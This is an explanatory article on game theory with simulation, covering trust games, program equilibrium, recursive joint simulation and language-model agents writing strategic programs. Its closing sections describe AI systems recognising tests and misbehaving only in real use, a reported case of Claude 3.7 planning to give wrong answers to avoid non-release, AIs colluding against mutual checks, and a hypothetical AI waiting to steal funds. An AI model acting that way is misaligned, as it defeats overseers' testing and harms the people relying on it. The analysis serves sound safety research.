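Partial trust helps because Alice can still choose it after she simulates Bob's robot. In the plain trust game, Bob only has to make trusting the robot as good for Alice as walking out, which leaves her no gain to cover the simulation fee. Here he has to make full trust as good for her as partial trust, which is worth 5.9. Simulation also gives him a reason to accept this limit, because Alice fully trusts the threshold robot when she simulates.

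The equilibrium exists as long as simulation costs less than about 4.8. As the cost falls to zero, Alice's payoff rises to 5.9 and Bob's stays at 17.2. Pure-strategy simulation would give Alice 17.6 and Bob 20 in this game too, so with unpredictable randomness Alice still loses most of what she could have gained, and Bob loses a little as well.

These numbers assume that a simulation reveals the robot's exact probabilities. If Alice had to estimate them from test runs, she would need a couple of hundred runs to reliably distinguish a cooperation rate of 88.2% from one of 83.3%. With fewer, Bob would presumably lower the robot's cooperation rate a bit further. Kovařík, Sauerberg and colleagues leave this version, in which the simulator sees only random samples, to future work.

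### When partial trust is enough

The general theorem covers games in which the simulator either walks out, leaving both players with 0, or chooses one of several levels of trust, and the simulated player either cooperates or defects. At every level, cooperation benefits both players, but the simulated player gains more by defecting, which gives the simulator a loss. Higher levels of trust increase both players' gains from cooperation, as well as the simulator's loss and the simulated player's gain from defection. The games must also meet a technical condition about ties.

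Some lower level of trust must also offer the simulator a better ratio of gain to risk than full trust. In the example, partial trust risks 25 to gain 10, while full trust risks 100 to gain 20. Lending Bob half the money would not help, even if the robot didn't notice, because Alice would risk 50 to gain 10, the same ratio as full trust. She could get the same average result by tossing a coin to choose between full trust and walking out.

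Finally, the simulated player's payoff from cooperating under full trust must be high enough compared with the other payoffs. If all these conditions hold and simulation is cheap enough, some equilibrium is better for both players than any Nash equilibrium of the base game. In this equilibrium, when the simulator doesn't simulate, she uses the second-highest level of trust, not counting levels that are never worth choosing.

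The last condition is easy to miss. The paper illustrates its definition with a game in which full trust gives the same payoffs as above, a second level gives (10, 10) or (−20, 20), and a third gives (5, 3) or (−1, 6). The third level is so safe that Alice would choose it even for a robot that defects five times out of six. When she mixes between simulating and the second level, as in the theorem's equilibrium, such a robot earns Bob 15.31, while the two robots he is meant to use earn him 15.29. He would therefore deviate, so this equilibrium fails, though the game may have other good ones. Raising Bob's payoff for honest full trust from 20 to 21 is enough to repair it.

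### Trust combined with coordination

In a pure coordination game, where the players only need to choose matching actions, mixed-strategy simulation helps them avoid the worst mismatches. But it can't give both of them more than they would get by agreeing on the best option. It is more useful when the players need to trust each other as well as coordinate.

In one of the paper's examples, Alice and Bob can each opt out at the start for a payoff of 1 or choose one of two ventures. If they choose different ventures, both get 0. If they choose the same one, they play a trust game. Cooperation gives them 20 each, but if Bob defects, he gets 40 and Alice gets −99. If Alice walks out at that stage, she gets 9 in the first venture or 10 in the second, and Bob loses 99. Without simulation, both opt out at the start.

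Bob's robots will still shade until trust is no better for Alice than walking out. But walking out of a venture they have both joined is worth 9 or 10 to her, far more than the 1 she gets by opting out at the start, so she can afford to pay for simulation. Simulation is also useful because it shows her which venture the robot has joined.

Bob slightly prefers the first venture, where he can shade more, and Alice prefers the second. In equilibrium, he sends a robot to the second venture with probability 1 − c/9, and she simulates more than 99% of the time. She earns 10 − 10c/9 and he earns about 21.7. The general result requires the two players to have different favourite ventures and the simulated player to lose enough when the simulator walks out.

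### Random passwords, and the difficulty of a general rule

Mixed-strategy simulation is the weaker kind, but it leads to better outcomes in some games because it doesn't reveal a random password. Kovařík, Sauerberg and colleagues build such a game by adding a password and an opt-out for Bob to the partial-trust game. Pure-strategy simulation drives Bob to opt out, which is worse for both players than Alice walking out. With mixed-strategy simulation, the game still has an equilibrium that makes both better off. Pure-strategy simulation does better in the plain trust game, so neither kind is better in general.

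There is probably no simple test for which games benefit from mixed-strategy simulation. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether such simulation adds an equilibrium better than any in the base game. This holds whether "better" means better for both players, better for one of them, a higher total payoff or a higher payoff for whoever gets less.

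The proof combines two identical trust games with a game based on a hard puzzle about networks. In the trust games, Bob cooperates in one or the other at random and Alice always simulates to find out which, so simulation reliably gives Alice 1 − c and Bob 1. Without simulation, they can each get 1 if the network contains a certain pattern, and otherwise they get 0. Simulation therefore helps exactly when the pattern is missing. Strictly, this makes the problem co-NP-hard, like the corresponding problem for pure-strategy simulation. It is NP-hard only in a broader sense of the term, but the practical difficulty is the same.

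### Is this the fragility that economists found?

Morgan and Vardy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, find a failure similar to the one in the trust game. In many standard models, including competition over quantities and over the prices of differentiated products, even a small cost of observing the leader makes commitment worthless. The leader in those models chooses from a continuous range, as Bob does when he sets a cooperation rate. Both results may arise because the leader can make small deviations that barely change the observer's reply.

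The causes are different. In the contests that Morgan and Várdy studied earlier, the follower learns nothing by paying, because the leader's payoff has a single peak and she never randomises. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer likewise attribute the later results to the absence of mixed equilibria when actions are continuous.

Bob's payoff has more than one peak because it rises as his robot defects more often, drops when Alice changes her reply, and then rises again. He can therefore be indifferent between two very different robots, and in the partial-trust game he randomises between them. Cooperation fails in the plain trust game because Alice makes no profit from trusting any robot he is willing to send. She would have no reason to pay to simulate even if she were unsure which of them he had sent.

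Morgan and Várdy find that commitment keeps its full value in tournaments, where the follower can pay a small fee to see the leader's result, including the effect of luck, instead of the leader's effort. The follower then has something to learn even when certain of the effort. Similarly, pure-strategy simulation shows Alice how the robot's random choice came out, while mixed-strategy simulation shows her only the odds Bob set.

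The two kinds of failure also have different remedies. A few firms that always steal gave Alice enough reason to simulate under pure-strategy simulation, but they wouldn't help under mixed-strategy simulation, because the other firms would still shade until trusting them earned her nothing.

Firms that are more honest than they need to be would help. Suppose a fifth of firms always send a fully cooperative robot, and simulation costs 2. In one equilibrium, Alice simulates two thirds of the time and otherwise trusts without simulating. The other firms nearly always send a robot that cooperates 83.3% of the time, but 2.5% of the time they send one that always defects. Alice earns 2 on average, all of it from the honest firms. Those firms earn only 20, while the others earn 33.3.

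## When both players can simulate: program equilibrium and AI agents

Predicting Bob's move doesn't help Alice in the prisoner's dilemma, because she can't commit to cooperating if he does. She can make that commitment if each player submits a computer program that reads the other program's source code and then chooses a move. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the players choose programs, so neither player would gain by submitting a different one.

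Kovařík and colleagues describe a simulation game as a program game in which only one player can read the other's code and has to pay to do so. In a full program game, Alice also decides in advance how her program will respond, instead of best-responding to what she learns, and Bob's program can read that decision.

### Programs that cooperate with copies

The payoffs are the same as before: 3 each if both players cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and if only one defects, 5 for the defector and 0 for the other. Since the 1980s, several researchers have independently proposed a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of it and otherwise defects. If both players submit this program, both get 3. If Bob submits anything else, Alice's program defects and he gets at most 1.

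In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any payoffs the players could reach by randomising independently, as long as each player gets at least their minimax payoff (as stated in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024). A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can hold them to when they respond as well as possible. In the prisoner's dilemma it is 1. The theorem therefore also allows lopsided outcomes. For example, Alice could always cooperate while Bob cooperates a third of the time, which gives her 1 and him about 4.33. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium.

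Matching copies is a fragile way to cooperate. In an interview with Filan (2026) on episode 49 of the podcast AXRP, Oesterheld points out that an extra space in one of the programs is enough to make both defect. They also defect if one program says "if the programs are the same, cooperate, else defect" and the other says "if the programs differ, defect, else cooperate", even though the two rules are equivalent. Players who write their programs separately would have to agree on the exact text beforehand.

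Another approach is a program that looks for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one. Two such programs cooperate with each other, even though each has to prove that the other will find a proof. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can prove the statement itself. If the statement "both programs cooperate" had a proof, each program would find one and cooperate, which would make the statement true. By Löb's theorem, the statement is therefore provable, and both programs cooperate. In practice, as Cooper and colleagues note, it may be impossible to prove much about the output of a large neural network.

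### Running the other program

Alice's program could avoid proofs by simply running Bob's program and copying its move. But if Bob's program does the same, it has to run Alice's program, which runs Bob's again, and neither ever chooses a move. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solves this with a program that sometimes cooperates without looking:

- With a small probability ε, cooperate.
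- Otherwise, run the other program against this one and copy its move.

Suppose both players submit this program with ε = 0.1. Each program in the chain has a 10% chance of cooperating immediately, so the chain ends after nine simulations on average. The last program cooperates, and each program above it copies the move it simulated, up to the real program. Both players therefore always cooperate and get 3.

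If Bob submits a program that always defects, Alice's program cooperates only in the 10% of cases where it doesn't simulate his. Bob then earns 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4 on average.

A program that defects only occasionally is harder to deter. Each time Bob's program defects against a cooperator, he gains 2. But it also defects in some of Alice's simulations, and he loses 3 each time her program copies a simulated defection. Her program simulates 90% of the time, so if he defects slightly more often, he loses 2.7 for every 2 he gains. In general, cooperation is stable if 3(1 − ε) ≥ 2, or ε ≤ 1/3. This limit depends on the payoffs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives 2/3 for a dilemma in which a lone defector gets 4 instead of 5.

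Only the behavior of Bob's program matters here, not how it is written. Oesterheld also proves that the simulating program cooperates with the standard proof-based ones, although they work quite differently. The simulating program nearly always does what its opponent does, so playing against it is much like playing against a copy of oneself.

This equilibrium depends on simulation being free. If running Bob's program cost Alice anything, she could save the cost by submitting a program that always cooperates, and Bob's program would still cooperate with it. But Bob would then do better to defect. Alice faces the same temptation to save the fee in the trust game. PrudentBot, a proof-based program, removes the temptation by cooperating only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. A program that always cooperates fails the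 second requirement, so PrudentBot defects against it.

### What simulation can and cannot sustain

Oesterheld's program doesn't extend easily to three players. Each program would have to simulate two others, and with ε = 0.1 each simulation would start 1.8 more on average, so the number could grow without end. The program also receives only one simulated move, which limits how precisely it can punish deviations.

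Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by controlling the random numbers that the simulated programs receive. Each program first reads a random sequence to determine how many earlier time steps there are. If there are none, it acts immediately. Otherwise it simulates all the programs at each earlier step, giving them the same sequence with some of the first entries removed. Each simulated program therefore has fewer earlier steps to simulate, so the simulations must end. The real program then responds to the whole history. If the programs store results instead of repeating simulations, the expected running time is finite and grows only polynomially in 1/ε.

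If these programs share a source of randomness, they can sustain any payoffs the players could reach by coordinating their moves, provided each player gets strictly more than their minimax payoff. Without shared randomness, they achieve a similar result only in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's move. An example is a prisoner's dilemma in which each player either takes $1 or gives the other $3.

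A game with three pirates shows what can go wrong in other cases. They have 30 gold pieces, and each gets 10 if all cooperate. A pirate who defects can take 14. If two pirates hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9, but one lawyer alone can't stop a defector. Suppose the first pirate's program defects with probability 3/4, using a part of the random sequence that is the same in every simulation within a run. When another program simulates it, either all the simulations in that run show a defection or none do, so each program detects the deviation at most 3/4 of the time. Without randomness shared between programs, the other two pirates can't coordinate their punishment. Both hire lawyers only 9/16 of the time, and the first pirate earns 10.75 on average. If they punish by defecting instead, he still earns about 10.66, more than the 10 he would get if all cooperated.

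Other designs have this problem too. Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared randomness, no simulation-based programs can achieve everything that Tennenholtz's can. Exactly which outcomes simulation-based programs can sustain without shared randomness is an open question.

### Watching a simulation together

Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, consider a device that simulates both players at once and shows them the result before they act. A single simulation would not lead to cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Agents who have watched it know they are in the real world and that nobody will respond to what they do next, so they defect.

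The result changes if the simulated agents have the same device. Each time the agents try to use it, the device runs a simulation with probability p and otherwise makes them act immediately. Simulations can therefore be nested, and each pair of agents sees everything that happened in the simulations below it. Only the real agents' moves affect the payoffs.

Kovarik and colleagues prove that this is strategically equivalent to a repeated game that continues with probability p after each round. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round, and the real interaction to the last. The equivalence holds even though only the last round counts for payoffs, because the chance that a given round is the last is multiplied by p with each round, just like the weight on each round's payoff in an ordinary repeated game with discounting.

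In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose both agents cooperate unless they have seen a defection, in which case they defect. An agent that has seen only cooperation has a 1 − p chance of being real. Defecting then earns 5. With probability p, the agent is in a simulation, and the real agents will see the defection and both defect, for a payoff of 1. Cooperating earns 3, so cooperation is stable when

3 ≥ 5(1 − p) + p,

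or p ≥ 1/2. Oesterheld's program needs simulation to happen at least 2/3 of the time, because it copies only the move it has just simulated, while these agents never forgive a defection.

The equivalence means that the unfair equilibria of repeated games also exist here. For example, one agent could demand to exploit the other whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten. Kovarik and colleagues expect that players would have to agree to use the device, since they must first delegate their decision to an agent that the device can simulate. If so, they would probably use it only when all of them expected to gain.

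As in the trust game, all of this assumes that the agents can't tell whether they are in a simulation.

### Programs written by language models

Language models can now write the programs for such games. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, began by testing whether models understand strategic code. They showed the models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with comments and class names removed, and 84% with every name scrambled.

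Agents based on the model Kimi K2 then wrote programs to play against each other. Each program played ten rounds of a base game, after which the agents saw the results and their opponent's code and wrote new programs. This happened ten times in each of ten runs. Some agents had instructions to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped. The base games were the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid and can take coins that belong to the other player.

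The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents, and all three types did best against cooperative agents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average payoffs to model a population in which more successful types become more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over, depending on the starting mix. In the Coin Game, the plain payoff maximisers always took over.

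These results are only weak evidence about program equilibrium. Each program played ten rounds, so it could reward or punish its opponent's earlier moves without reading code. The programs relied on reading code mostly at the start. In the prisoner's dilemma, they settled on simple strategies similar to tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move.

### When programs know only part of the code

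Real agents will rarely see all of each other's code. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) models programs that receive only a probability distribution over the programs they might face. It uses eight programs and a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1. A program cooperates if the probability of facing an opponent it would be willing to cooperate with is at least α, its level of caution. Transparency runs from 0, where programs learn nothing about their opponent, to 1, where they know exactly which program they face.

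Cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency rose. With α at 0.8 and information based on how the programs behave, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 led to mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium existed, and every simulated population of programs reached it. With α at 0.5, a transparency of 0.14 was enough, or 0.07 if the information came from similarities in the code. With α at 1, programs needed full transparency to cooperate. The sharp thresholds depend on an assumption about an unsolved problem in logic. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but there is no single threshold.

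What the players learn about each other's programs also matters. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other side observes, the pure equilibria lead to the same outcomes as in the base game. Testing a program on a fixed set of inputs has this weakness, because the program can behave differently on all other inputs.

They also point out that people may not want AIs to cooperate with each other. Suppose two AIs are assigned to check each other's work. Each would gain by reporting the other, but both would do better if neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation means colluding against the people who rely on the checks. In that case, it may be better to limit what the AIs can learn about each other.

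### Do real AI agents fit the assumptions?

Oesterheld gives Filan the example of a charity that publishes the source code of the AI it uses to allocate donations. Others could then read or run the code, but this helps only if the same code makes the decisions. For a language model, the weights, prompt and sampling settings must also match, because changing any of them could change its behaviour. This kind of mismatch has already been exploited in ordinary software. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) cites HP printers that accepted other companies' ink cartridges in tests but rejected them after a later update.

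Disclosure also reduces privacy, as when a simulation reveals Bob's password. Kovarik and colleagues think agents should be able to cooperate without sharing all their code, since showing that you don't plan to betray someone shouldn't require revealing a bank password. The results on partial transparency offer some support for this view, but they come from a library of eight small programs, and the more cautious programs needed much more information.

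The hardest assumption to guarantee is probably that an agent can't recognise a simulation. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* illustrates this with a company that runs an AI coding assistant through 1,000 tests and releases it for 10,000 real tasks if it never inserts a security flaw. The company initially puts the chance that the AI is misaligned, meaning that it wants to insert flaws in real use, at 50%. If a misaligned AI inserted flaws in a fixed 1% of tasks, it would almost certainly fail the testing, and a clean record would reduce the odds of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000.

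A strategic AI would choose its rate to suit its goals. If it couldn't distinguish tests from real tasks, and gained nothing from release except the chance to insert flaws, its best rate would be about 1 in 1,000. It would then have a 37% chance of passing and would insert about ten flaws after release. If it could recognise every test, it would always pass, so the company would learn nothing from the tests.

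| Misaligned AI's behaviour | Chance of passing 1,000 tests | Chance that an AI that passes is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Inserts flaws in a fixed 1% of tasks | 0.004% | Less than 1 in 20,000 |
| Can't recognise tests and chooses the best rate | 37% | 27% |
| Recognises every test | 100% | 50% |

Between these extremes, an AI may occasionally see clear evidence of whether it is being tested or used for real. If such evidence is common enough in real use, the AI can behave perfectly until it sees some and then misbehave, so running more tests doesn't help. If the evidence appears mainly in tests, the AI may take its absence as a sign that the task is real and misbehave. Tests can then catch it, because some of them will also lack such evidence. A misaligned AI may also choose kinds of harm that the company can't recognise, which no number of tests would reveal.

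Models had begun to recognise tests by 2025. In one example from the same paper, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 concluded that it was being tested for release and that a high score in biology would prevent its release. It planned to give some wrong answers, then suspected that the test was about its ethics and answered correctly. Bobble's AI might find it easier to tell a test from a real deal, because a sandbox can imitate a bank transfer but can't put Alice's $100,000 in Bobble's account. If the AI can check whether the money has arrived, it can wait until then to steal it.
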